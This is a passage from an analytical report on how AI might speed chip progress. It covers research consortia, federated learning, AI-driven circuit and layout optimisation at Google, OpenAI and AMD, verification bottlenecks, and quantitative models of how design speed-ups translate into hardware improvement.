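Before sharing, the firm with 70% has costs 22% lower than those of the firm with 5%. Sharing would cut its costs by 7% but eliminate that advantage, so the firm with the most experience has the least reason to share it. This matters a great deal for AI chips because TSMC makes nearly all of them.

### Why firms keep their experience to themselves

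In 1987, when American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese rivals, fourteen of them agreed to share some research and set up Sematech, a consortium to improve manufacturing technology. The US government provided about half of its $200 million annual budget. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) examined how Sematech affected its members' own research.

One study compared the consortium's members with other US semiconductor firms, allowing for lasting differences between firms and industry-wide changes. Membership reduced a firm's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or about $300 million a year for all members together. This reduction is consistent with members no longer duplicating one another's work. However, firms chose whether to join, and the data included only six of the fourteen members.

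If that interpretation is right, Sematech made research cheaper without necessarily making progress faster, because firms that do the same amount of useful research for less money should not see their productivity grow any faster. Irwin and Klenow's estimates of productivity were too imprecise to show whether its growth sped up. The same could happen with AI. Any engineering time saved by pooling will speed up progress only if firms use it for more research instead of cutting their budgets.

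Sematech also shows how firms limit what they share. At first, equipment makers that developed products with its help had to wait a year before selling them to non-members, but Sematech suspended this rule in 1991 after heavy criticism. It also rejected an application from the US subsidiary of Hitachi, a Japanese company. Small firms said they couldn't afford the fees or spare their best engineers. Three members had left by early 1993, complaining that Sematech now gave money to equipment makers instead of developing processes. But Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and efficiency.

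More than half of Sematech's 400 technical staff were on loan from member firms, and several executives said that technology spread most easily through personal contact. AI can pool only what has been recorded, and some of the most useful knowledge at Sematech was probably not in any document or database.

Federated learning is meant to let firms pool their experience without revealing their data. Each firm trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central computer, which averages them and returns the updated model. *Application of Federated Machine Learning in Manufacturing* (2022) suggests that it could be useful in industry because laws and intellectual property make production data hard to obtain.

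*Lithography Hotspot Detection via Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Local Adaptation* (2021) applies the method to chip design firms, which can then learn to spot patterns that print badly without showing one another their layouts. It warns that if the firms' data differ too much, the shared model may perform poorly, or its training may never converge on a solution. Each firm therefore adapts the shared model to its own designs, much as a shared factory model would need corrections for each machine.

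*Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) deals with a different case, in which one company carries out some process steps and another company the rest. A fault may then be visible only when their data are combined. The researchers tested the idea by dividing two public datasets between hypothetical companies, so they did not need real companies to agree to take part.

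Federated learning keeps each firm's data private, but competitors still benefit from that data. A leading foundry that joined would help its rivals raise their yields. The method is more promising between firms that aren't rivals, such as a chipmaker and its equipment supplier. Equipment makers are well placed to pool experience because they sell the same machines to many factories, but they increasingly need their customers' data to do it. An applications director at Onto Innovation, which makes measurement equipment, said in Semiconductor Engineering that close matching now requires the chipmaker's own measurements and test results.

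Chip designers have similar worries about AI companies, because a model trained on one customer's circuits might reproduce parts of them for another. OpenAI and Anthropic say that by default they don't train their models on business customers' data. This protects the designs, but it also prevents the general models from learning from them. A customer can still train a private model on its own past projects, but the experience then stays inside the firm.

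Secrecy favours large firms. TSMC can pool data from all its fabs without asking a rival's permission, and it has far more wafers to learn from than a new entrant. AI could help it learn faster from its own production even if firms shared no experience with each other.

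## AI that improves circuits and layouts

AI can experiment much more easily in chip design than in a factory, because a circuit is only code until tape-out. Software can test a new version in minutes or hours without using any wafers.

### Propose, check and try again

Most systems of this kind run the same loop. A model proposes a change to a circuit's RTL or layout. EDA tools check that the new version still behaves correctly and estimate its PPA. The model then uses the results, including any error messages, to make its next proposal. This can work even if most proposals are bad, as long as the checks catch the bad ones. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song et al., 2025) describes a fast inner loop, in which a compiler rejects code with invalid syntax, and a slower outer loop, in which simulations or formal proofs find mistakes in the logic.

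*ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides this work between several AI agents. In one example, it designed a phase-locked loop, a circuit that keeps one signal in step with another. A checking agent ran the design and found that the frequency divider broke a rule about its components. A debugging agent turned the failure into a repair request, and the next version passed. The system also designed a small processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can carry out. It went from a written specification to a layout that passed its final physical checks, with no human help after the start.

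Much of the room for improvement is in how a circuit divides its work between clock ticks. Registers hold intermediate results from one tick to the next, and they take up area and use power. EDA software can simplify the logic between registers but normally leaves the registers where the designer put them, whereas a model that rewrites the RTL can move them.

雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an account from a Chinese technology news site, describes a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products. Adding the products one after another takes 15 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, takes only four steps for the same 15 additions. A designer who wants to split the addition between two clock ticks can put the registers before, between or after these steps.

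| Position of the registers | Addition steps before them | Addition steps after them | Bits to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any addition | 0 | 4 | 256 |
| After the first step | 1 | 3 | 136 |
| After the second step | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| After the third step | 3 | 1 | 38 |
| After the last step | 4 | 0 | 20 |

Moving the registers from the top row to the middle one cuts the storage by over 70%. But the multiplication and two addition steps must then fit into one clock cycle, or the whole chip needs a slower clock. The best position depends on the process node, the target speed and the neighbouring circuits, so it helps to try many versions.

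Such a change is also easy to get wrong. If a multiplier delivers its result after one tick instead of two, the circuits around it may read the result at the wrong time. The removed register may also have held data while the next circuit was busy. Without it, the new version could pass ordinary tests and then lose a number the first time a later circuit pauses. Engineers therefore use equivalence checking, in which software tries to prove that the old and new circuits respond the same way to every permitted sequence of inputs.

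Equivalence checking needs a trusted older version to compare with. For a new circuit, someone has to write down the correct behaviour, and AI is still much weaker at that. Wang and colleagues had ChipOmni write formal rules for 83 existing designs and then planted faults in the designs. The rules caught 18% of the faults, compared with 10% for rules written by the underlying language model alone. It is therefore safer to use AI to improve a circuit that engineers already trust than to have it produce both the circuit and its tests.

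PPA estimates become more reliable as a design gets closer to manufacture. Synthesis, the step that translates RTL into standard cells (small ready-made groups of transistors), gives a quick estimate of area but doesn't fully account for wiring. Suppose a model merges two adders that are never busy at the same time. The synthesis report will show a saving, but data from distant parts of the chip must now travel to the shared adder, and the extra wires and switches may take up the area saved.

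### AlphaChip and the dispute over layout

The best-known attempt to improve chips with AI is a layout method that Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). Google later named the method AlphaChip. It used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a higher score.

The task was to place macros, large blocks such as memory arrays, within one section of a chip. AlphaChip put the macros on a grid one at a time, starting with the largest. A conventional program then filled in the small standard cells around them, and the system calculated a cost along the lines of

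cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

where congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the cells are packed, and λ and γ are weights. To estimate the wire length quickly, the system drew a box around each group of points that had to be connected and added the box's width to its height. If three points sat at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), the estimate would be 3 + 5 = 8. After each complete layout, training made the network more likely to repeat choices that had led to a low cost.

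There are more than 10^2,500 ways to lay out 1,000 items on 1,000 grid squares. To handle so many possibilities, Google first trained AlphaChip on blocks from earlier chips, so that it would start a new block with some idea of what a good layout looks like. The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers on all the main measures, and that Google had used it for its next generation of AI chips.

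Critics doubted that AlphaChip's learning added anything. An older method, simulated annealing, starts from any layout and makes random changes. It keeps every change that improves the layout's score, and keeps one that worsens the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T starts high and falls over time. At T = 1, a change that worsens the score by 1 has a 37% chance of being kept, while at T = 0.2 the chance is under 1%. The search can therefore escape poor layouts early on and settle on one later. A group inside Google compared AlphaChip with annealing and found that annealing did better, but the company declined to publish the group's paper.

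In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Google had released only some of its code, so they rebuilt the rest. In their tests, simulated annealing usually scored better than Google's method on the formula Google used to rate layouts, and a commercial tool from Cadence usually gave better final layouts. They also found that the formula poorly predicted the quality of the finished circuit, and that Google's code began with cell positions from a commercial tool, which the *Nature* paper had not made clear. Igor Markov, an engineer at Synopsys, collected these and other objections in a critique that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2024.

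*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 and investigated. In September 2024 it replaced the warning with an addendum from the researchers and let the paper stand. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean answered the critics that November in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that the San Diego group had skipped training on earlier blocks, the central idea of the method. They said the group had also used one-twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on older process nodes. Google's researchers also said the starting positions made no measurable difference.

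The objection that critics skipped AlphaChip's pre-training is serious, because a test without it can't show how much pre-training helps. But the critics had a good reason for leaving it out, since Google did not release a pre-trained version until 2024. Nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison on the chips that matter most, because the company keeps their designs secret.

Google also reported that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of its TPU v5e chip, 15 of the v5p and 25 of Trillium, with wires on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. These figures could be accurate even if the critics are right, because they compare AlphaChip with Google's engineers, whereas the critics compared it with other software. The comparison with software matters more for the rate of chip improvement. Chipmakers could already buy automatic layout tools, so AlphaChip speeds up progress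 only to the extent that it outperforms them.

### Rewriting arithmetic circuits

Later work used language models to improve a circuit's logic rather than its layout. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google's engineers gave it the RTL for an arithmetic circuit that a TPU uses to multiply matrices. The circuit was already highly optimised, but AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in it. The engineers confirmed that the simpler version was correct and put it into an upcoming TPU.

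The saving AlphaEvolve found was very weak evidence of faster hardware progress. Google acknowledged in its technical report that the synthesis tools had independently found the same saving later in the design process, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported larger gains in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes changes to Jalapeño, the chip whose nine-month development OpenAI credits partly to its models. According to 雷峰网, OpenAI's engineers began with the small model o3-mini in early 2025. They later used models for circuits that add, multiply and convert numbers in the chip's vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, and for the low-precision multiplication in its matrix unit.

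One rewritten multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder became about 15% smaller and still took two cycles. OpenAI's team estimated that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% across the whole vector unit and 10% across the matrix unit. The multiplier has also worked in finished silicon, which is stronger evidence than a simulation. OpenAI has not released the gate-level circuits from before and after the changes, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the models changed or how good the original versions were. A first-generation chip from a new design team may well have had more room for improvement than a mature product.

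A 10% area saving in one unit cuts the chip's cost by much less than 10%. If the standard cells in the two units covered 40% of the die, the savings would make the die 4 to 5% smaller. The logic dies in Nvidia's B200 account for about $900 of its $6,400 cost. On a chip with the same costs, the smaller die would save around $45, or less than 1%.

The designers could do better by filling the space with more arithmetic units. If each matrix unit is 10% smaller, 11% more of them fit in the same area. For workloads that spend most of their time on matrix arithmetic, the chip could then be nearly 11% faster for the same manufacturing cost, but only if its power supply, cooling and memory could keep up. A chip running a language model often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating, and the extra units would then add little speed.

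### AMD's graphics processor

OpenAI's work with AMD is a harder test, because AMD's engineers had spent years optimising the design. The models rewrote RTL for the parts of AMD's flagship GPU that calculate, control and move data, and Synopsys tools checked each change and estimated its effects. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA), and says the two companies made roughly a year of engineering progress in less than five months. In *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, Ferreira (2026) wrote that the year of work was "allegedly" condensed.

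Some of the changes are in a design that AMD has already sent for manufacturing, and others are in the production files for later versions. AMD would be unlikely to risk an expensive set of masks on changes it didn't trust, so this is good evidence that the new circuits are correct. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in important parts of its next flagship CPU. These gains may be more typical than the 14% gain on the GPU, which was the best result there.

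The companies haven't said how the 14% divides between power, performance and area, so a buyer who cares about speed could gain much less than 14%. The circuit could be 14% smaller and otherwise unchanged. If AMD multiplies the three measures together, a circuit that is 3% faster, uses 5% less power and takes up 5% less area would also score 14%, because 1.03 ÷ (0.95 × 0.95) = 1.14.

The figure also doesn't apply to the whole GPU. If the improved circuits covered a fifth of the chip and all became 14% smaller, the chip would shrink by under 3%. AMD has not published measurements from finished chips. Such measurements would be more informative than the estimates because they would include the effects of wiring, heat and memory on real programs.

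Even if the entire GPU became 14% better value, that would be much less than a year of progress by the standards of AI chips. Suppose price-performance improves by 35% a year, slightly faster than the slower of Epoch AI's long-run trends. The gain is then equivalent to

log(1.14) ÷ log(1.35) = 0.44 years

or a little over five months. At the recent rate of 49% a year, it would be four months.

OpenAI's comparison gives a longer time because it measures the gain only against what engineers would normally achieve by refining one existing design. The 35% trend also includes new process nodes, new architectures, better memory and changes in price. If a year of refinement produces 14%, everything else would have to contribute about 18% a year to reach the trend, since 1.14 × 1.18 is about 1.35. A model could therefore do a year of refinement in five months without speeding up most of the sources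 of progress.

However, if the 14% improvement every five months continued, it would amount to 37% a year from refinement alone, more than the whole 35% trend.

### Tests on small processors

Because AMD's circuits are secret, OpenAI also tested its models on two public RISC-V processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one version of the task, the model had to modify a core's existing RTL so that it ran programs faster. In the other, it received only a written specification and a template for the connections, and had to design the core. 雷峰网 reports that OpenAI scored 9,881 runs. A design got zero if it failed a functional test or took up more than 16 times the original core's area. Otherwise its score depended on its maximum clock speed and on how many instructions it completed per clock tick when running programs the model had not seen.

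GPT-6.2 Astra had comparatively high average scores on both cores with a budget of about 112,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Models of every generation generally did better designing a core from the specification than modifying the old one. This is plausible because an existing core's structure limits what a model can change, while a new core can have a different number of stages and more arithmetic units from the start.

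But the scoring rewarded speed much more than efficiency. A core that was twice as fast and ten times as large as the original would have scored well, even though ten copies of the original would fit in the same area and do five times as much work as the larger core, provided that the work could be divided among them. Cores built from the specification may also have left out features of the original, such as performance counters and additional instructions. The clock speeds came from Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, rather than from a finished layout. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to compare models, but its scores are weak evidence of how much better a commercial chip would become.

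Simulated scores can also depend on how long the simulation runs. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, had AI agents develop a RISC-V core and tested it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The agents tried changing the parts of the core that predict which instructions come next. The new version needed fewer clock cycles than the old one over 10 rounds of a standard benchmark program, but 9.98% more over 8,000 rounds.

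The agents then examined each round separately. From the 2nd round to the 237th, the changed core used 2.6% fewer cycles than the original. From the 238th round on, it used about 10% more. At those rates, about 60 slow rounds would have cancelled the early savings, so any test shorter than roughly 300 rounds would have made the worse design look faster.

The cause was in another part of the core, which predicts when an instruction that reads memory should wait for earlier instructions to finish writing to it. After a certain kind of error, this part made the reading instruction wait. Waiting prevented further errors but also kept the core from ever detecting that the wait was unnecessary. The agents fixed the problem by clearing the prediction after an error. Both versions of the core gave correct answers throughout, so a check on behaviour alone would have missed the problem.

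Simulating all 8,000 rounds of the test took 3.9 hours, while running them on the FPGA took 24.5 minutes, including the time to prepare it. Even so, the agents couldn't test every candidate this way. For three changes that they eventually adopted, the records list 29 candidate designs, of which 27 went through simulation, six reached the FPGA stage and two ran on the actual board. An AI chip has far more circuits than this small core, so its designers have to choose even more carefully which candidates to test at length.

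The finished core completed 5.61 rounds per second for each megahertz of clock speed, compared with 1.36 for the simple core the agents started from. Most of this improvement came from well-known techniques that a person had suggested, such as running several instructions at once and out of order. Once these were in place, further changes raised the figure by only 3%, from 5.44 to 5.61, although the clock speed also rose from 100 to 130 megahertz. The final figure was 12% above the one published for NaxRiscv, an open-source core, but the new core used more than twice as many of the FPGA's logic elements. Itoh and Kadomoto note that the published cores used different settings and memory, so the comparison is only approximate.

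### Whether the gains can continue

There is some smallest circuit that can multiply two numbers at a given speed. Each saving brings a multiplier's design closer to that limit and leaves less to find, as in Muth's model of a search through a fixed set of methods. 雷峰网 describes a rule of thumb that, late in the development of a flagship chip, even a 1 or 2% improvement in power, performance and area (PPA) takes a great deal of engineering. By that standard, AMD's 14% means the models found savings that engineers had missed in years of work. But it doesn't show that the models could save as much again in the same circuits.

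The following table shows why this matters, assuming a new chip generation every two years and a trend of 35% a year without AI. The figures are also based on the generous assumption that AI improves the value of the whole chip by as much as AMD's best result.

| Gain from AI in each generation, on top of earlier gains | Price-performance after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 14% once, then nothing | 23 |
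| 14%, then half as much each time | 26 |
| 14% every time | 39 |

If the gains halve each time, they eventually total about 30%, a head start of less than eleven months. Both middle rows are level effects, so the long-run yearly rate stays at 35%. In the last row, it rises to 44%.

If the AI's circuits were 14% better in every generation than the ones engineers would have designed without it, that would match the second row, though it sounds like the last. The rate of improvement rises only if the AI's lead over unaided engineers keeps growing.

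Google's figures for AlphaChip are some of the only public evidence on this point, and they show a growing lead, from 3.2% to 6.2% shorter wires over three chips. But wires in the last chip were only about 3% shorter than they would have been if the lead had stayed at 3.2%, and 3% less wire doesn't make a chip 3% faster. Google also used AlphaChip on different blocks in each generation, so some of the increase may come from the choice of blocks.

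One plausible way for the lead to keep growing is for the models to keep improving. OpenAI went from o3-mini to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than two years, and with Synopsys it is developing GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to run EDA tools and interpret their reports. A better model can find savings that an earlier one missed and waste fewer expensive tests on hopeless candidates. On a fixed task, though, even a perfect model can't improve on the smallest possible circuit.

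The other is to change the task. A new process node alters the trade-off between logic and wiring, and new number formats need new arithmetic circuits, so each generation brings new design work. Most of that work would only maintain the AI's lead, because the problems would be new to engineers too. Larger gains could come from architectures that engineers would not have thought of. The better scores for cores designed from a specification are encouraging, but the models in that test could use far more area than the originals, and engineers have already explored small processors thoroughly. Architectural changes are also harder to check, since there may be no older circuit that behaves in the same way. Verification already takes over 60% of the design cycle, according to Zang and colleagues, and unfamiliar architectures would add to it.

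## AI that shortens the design schedule

Because verification takes up over 60% of the design cycle, AI can save only so much time by speeding up everything else. If one stage follows another, the length of a project is

new time = old time × (v ÷ a + (1 − v) ÷ b)

where v is the share of the time that verification takes, a is how many times faster AI makes verification, and b is how many times faster it makes all the other work. The table applies this to a 20-month project with v at 0.6.

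| Verification | All other work | New length |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 5 times faster | 13.6 months |
| No faster | Takes no time at all | 12 months |
| Twice as fast | No faster | 14 months |
| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 10 months |

Making verification twice as fast saves about as much time as making everything else five times as fast. Without faster verification, AI could not halve the schedule even if it did all the other work instantly. These figures are rough because the stages overlap in practice.

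### Why verification is slow

Engineers can't test every input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years. Engineers can formally prove that a circuit as regular as an adder is correct, but such proofs become very hard for large parts of a chip, so they also run chosen and random tests in simulation. They list the situations that the tests ought to reach, such as a full queue or two requests that arrive in the same clock tick, and call the share reached so far "coverage".

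The last few situations on the list take the longest to reach. If one random test in a million reaches a particular situation, engineers will need a million tests on average to see it once. An AI system that can analyse the RTL might write a test that reaches it directly. It could also read the records of failed tests, look for the cause of a failure and propose a repair. But somebody has to rerun the tests after each repair, and a better language model doesn't make the simulator faster.

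Cutting verification short can easily lengthen the design schedule. Suppose a company saves two months this way, but the chance of a fault that requires new masks and wafers rises from 20% to 50%. If such a repair takes eight months, the average delay from repairs rises from 1.6 months to 4. That increase of 2.4 months is more than the two months saved.

### Dividing the work between agents

Systems of AI agents can divide chip design much as human teams do. One agent turns the written specification into an architecture that lists the blocks and their connections. Several others write the RTL for different blocks at the same time. A testing agent writes tests from the specification, a debugging agent traces failures to their causes, and a layout agent runs the EDA tools and reports which circuits are too slow. Wang and colleagues' ChipOmni, for example, has separate checking and debugging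 agents. Such a system can start work on a failed test immediately, whereas an engineer might not see it until the next morning.

If the specification is ambiguous, agents built on the same language model may misread it in the same way when they write the design and its tests, and the faulty design will then pass the tests. Engineers can guard against this by checking the design against an independent reference. For RISC-V processors, a good one is Spike, a program that simulates how a correct RISC-V processor behaves. Engineers can run the same software on Spike and on the new design, and the first difference in behavior shows roughly where to look for the fault.

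The startup Verkor's agent system, Design Conductor, designed a RISC-V processor called VerCore. According to devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt*, the system went from a 219-word requirements document to a finished layout in 12 hours. Verkor used Spike to check the processor. The design reached 1.48 gigahertz on a simulated 7-nanometre process, and its benchmark score was about that of a 2010 or 2011 Intel Celeron, a budget processor.

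VerCore is an impressive demonstration of a whole design flow without human help, but it was not ready to sell. According to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, Verkor had tested the design only in simulation and had not manufactured it. Verkor's team estimated that a production-ready design would still need five to ten experts. The agents sometimes pursued debugging ideas that a human engineer would have dropped, and the computing they needed grew faster than the complexity of the design. If the computing needed grew with the square of a design's size, for example, a chip 100 times larger would need 10,000 times as much.

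Verkor's next system, Conductor 2.0, designed an AI accelerator called VerTQ in 80 hours, according to BriefGlance's *AI Designs AI Chip in 80 Hours, Slashing LLM Memory Usage*. That figure covers only the design. VerTQ compresses a language model's KV cache, the stored results that save the model from reprocessing earlier text, to less than a quarter of its usual size. Verkor finished the design less than two months after Google announced TurboQuant, the compression method VerTQ uses.

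Commercial design tools used AI before these agents appeared. Synopsys sells DSO.ai and Cadence sells Cerebrus, which both use reinforcement learning to search for better design settings. The blog article *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) collects results that the vendors' customers have endorsed. At the chipmaker Renesas, one engineer reportedly did in ten days what had taken several engineers months. Renesas also reported that another Synopsys tool, VSO.ai, raised verification productivity by 30% and cut the number of situations its tests missed by a factor of ten.

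Vendors choose which results to publish, so these are probably among the best. Even if accurate, the gains would shorten a whole project by much less than the most striking example suggests. If 30% higher productivity made verification 30% faster, the 12 months of verification in a 20-month project would shrink to a little over nine, cutting the total by 14%.

These tools are already widely used. The same article cites an estimate that Cerebrus went from 180 tape-outs to over 1,000 in two years and that all ten of the largest digital chip customers have adopted it. Recent rates of hardware improvement therefore already include some of the benefit. GPT-Synopsys could add to that benefit by taking over work that engineers now do between runs of the EDA tools, but the runs would take as long as before.

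### Jalapeño's timetable

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a test on a full-size commercial chip, but published accounts of how long it took differ widely. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, Lorica (2026) mentioned hearing nine, 16 and 19 months.

The figures mostly measure different intervals. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a talk in which OpenAI's engineers dated the architecture concept to late 2024 and counted roughly nine months from the first RTL to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the first hiring to mid-2024 and the tape-out to November 2025. They also report that by late August 2026 the team had had real chips to work with for only three months, so the first must have arrived around May.

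| Date | Event | Months from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team | −16 |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | About −12 |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | −9 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory | +6 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results | +9 |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | +13 |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned production | About +24 |

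The 19 months may cover the period from the architecture concept to the first chips, which lasted about a year and a half. According to ServeTheHome's account of the talk, OpenAI's coding model, Codex, was running on the chip in early 2026. That date doesn't fit a November tape-out, because a wafer started after it would normally become finished chips between April and June.

The nine months began with the first RTL, according to the engineers' talk. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* guesses that they began later, at the RTL freeze, the point after which designers stop changing the logic, and ended at tape-out. In that case, they would have covered little more than layout. ServeTheHome reports that the team was still making major changes on the day of the freeze. The team repeatedly simulated workloads, changed the RTL, and checked the effects on correctness and layout, rather than completing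 the specification first.

Schedules should be compared from the same starting point. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* reports that an advanced chip usually takes 18 to 24 months, and often longer, including architecture design. HotHardware's figure of two to three years also starts from the concept. The comparable figure for Jalapeño is therefore 12 to 16 months, not nine. That is between a tenth and two-thirds shorter than usual, depending on which figures are compared. Roach (2026), in *This is how AI should be used*, reports that OpenAI halved the typical time, which is within this range.

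Design is also only part of the time it takes to produce new hardware. Jalapeño will take a little under three and a half years from the first hiring to large-scale production. Nine more months of design would have made that a little over four years, so a much shorter design schedule cut the whole project by less than a fifth.

### How much of the speed came from AI

In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for Jalapeño's fast development: close cooperation between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and the use of OpenAI's own models. Broadcom did a large share of the work, handling the chip's implementation and supplying networking technology, while OpenAI designed the architecture. Broadcom had already worked on Google's TPUs and other companies' custom chips, so it brought tested circuits and an established working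 relationship with TSMC.

Shan and colleagues think the timetable supports claims that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Starting from scratch may have helped too, because OpenAI did not have to keep the chip compatible with older software.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the amount of time the models saved was "very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. But in a Business Insider interview cited in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, he said the models had shortened the schedule by weeks, and that human designers could have found all of the models' optimisations. One improvement was already about twentieth on the engineers' list, and they would have needed at least another month to reach it.

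That example suggests that the models mainly relieved a shortage of engineering time. However, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with shortening the loops of design, measurement and verification as well as improving the arithmetic circuits. If so, the total saving was probably more than a few weeks, but OpenAI has not said how much time each use saved.

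A single project isn't enough to separate these causes, because nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI. Some projects also finish quickly by chance. Suppose that similar chips take 20 months on average from concept to tape-out, with a standard deviation of 5 months. About one in 18 would then finish within 12 months without AI, and companies are more likely to announce their fastest projects than their typical ones.

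A company could test the effect much better by giving AI tools to a random half of its design teams and comparing how long each team took to reach the same coverage and the same power, performance and area. Comparing OpenAI's next chip with its previous one will be a weaker test, because the same team will have more experience and a working design to reuse. AMD's comparison, a year of refinement done in less than five months, is also weak because the year is an estimate of how long its engineers would have taken.

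The evidence on software is somewhat clearer. A new chip is of little use until engineers have written kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's main calculations on it. OpenAI found that kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than existing ones written by experts for selected parts of one language model. With AI's help, the team also got three models that were not in its original plan running within two months. AI may therefore shorten the time between a chip's arrival and its first useful work, even where AI's effect on the time to tape-out is unclear.

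### From faster design to better chips

A team that can design faster can compare more designs before it chooses one. Suppose that the price-performance of possible designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the best of two designs will beat the mean by 2.8%, the best of four by 5.1%, and the best of 16 by 8.8%. Each doubling adds less than the one before. If designers always try 16 designs instead of one, every generation will be about 8.8% better than it would have been, which is a level effect.

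The designers also have to recognise the best design before anyone manufactures it. If their simulator's errors also had a standard deviation of 5%, they would sometimes pick the wrong design, and the gain from 16 designs would fall to about 6%. Shan and colleagues report that the Jalapeño team's simulator came within 5% of measured hardware. That is very good for planning software but may be too coarse to rank designs that differ by a few per cent.

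A shorter schedule also lets designers wait longer before deciding what the chip should do well. The proportions of text that language models read, store and write have changed greatly as the models moved from answering questions to reasoning and then to acting as agents. If a chip lost 1% of its efficiency for every month between the choice of architecture and its first use, choosing the architecture a year later, with the same date of first use, would make the chip about 13% more efficient when it entered service. This too would be a one-time gain that doesn't increase the rate of improvement.

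Specialised chips can bring larger gains, but they are useful for fewer tasks. Jalapeño is for inference, which means running finished models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that it isn't designed for training new ones, for which OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others. Within inference, the team avoided narrow specialisation by having the same chip read prompts and write answers. Some systems split these jobs between two groups of chips, which leaves chips in one group idle whenever the balance of work shifts.

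In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Specialisation and faster design can explain only part of this advantage, because Jalapeño also uses a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison, since it uses the same type of memory and the same TSMC manufacturing process. They estimate that the two systems produce almost the same number of words per dollar, although Rubin was using a time-saving technique that Jalapeño did not yet use. They watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the figures.

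Some of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom charging a lower margin than Nvidia. If AI makes design easier, more companies may make their own chips, and Axios reports that Anthropic is looking into doing so. Competition could then push prices down, but margins can't fall indefinitely, so these gains in price-performance would also stop.

Shorter gaps between generations could have a growth effect, but faster design doesn't automatically shorten them. Companies work on several generations at once. OpenAI's second-generation chip was well under way and its third was taking shape before the first went into use. A company that needs two years per design can release a chip every year if it has two teams. If AI halved the design time, one team could release a chip every year, which would save the company money but not improve its chips any faster. To improve them faster, the company would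 have to keep both teams and release twice as many designs.

Even then, the result depends on whether hardware improves with each new design or with each year. In the table, a new process node raises price-performance by 30% every two years, and new designs add to that.

| Designs released every two years | Gain from each design | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 25% |
| Two | 20% | 37% |
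| Two | 9.5% | 25% |

In the second row, designers find as much to improve in one year as they used to find in two, and the yearly rate of improvement is higher for as long as they can sustain this. In the last row, new ideas and components arrive no faster than before, so releasing designs twice as often only divides the same progress into smaller steps.

A second version of Jalapeño was in the factory by August 2026, nine months after the first tape-out. Shan and colleagues report that it does about 25% more work per watt. Epoch AI found that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, so this gain is equivalent to eight months of ordinary progress, and the revision roughly kept pace with the trend. The first version of a first chip probably also had more faults to correct than later generations will.

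Faster design helps least when a chip's main advantage comes from a new process node. A chip that needs TSMC's A14 process can't enter volume production before 2028, however soon its designers finish. With faster design, they could start later and use newer information about workloads, but buyers would wait just as long.

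## Whether better chips and better AI would speed each other up

Chipmakers have needed more and more research to produce new process nodes. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of transistors takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI could do some of that extra work. Because AI runs on chips, better chips would let AI do more research, which could lead to still better chips. Whether this loop would speed up or fade depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

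### Counting the researchers

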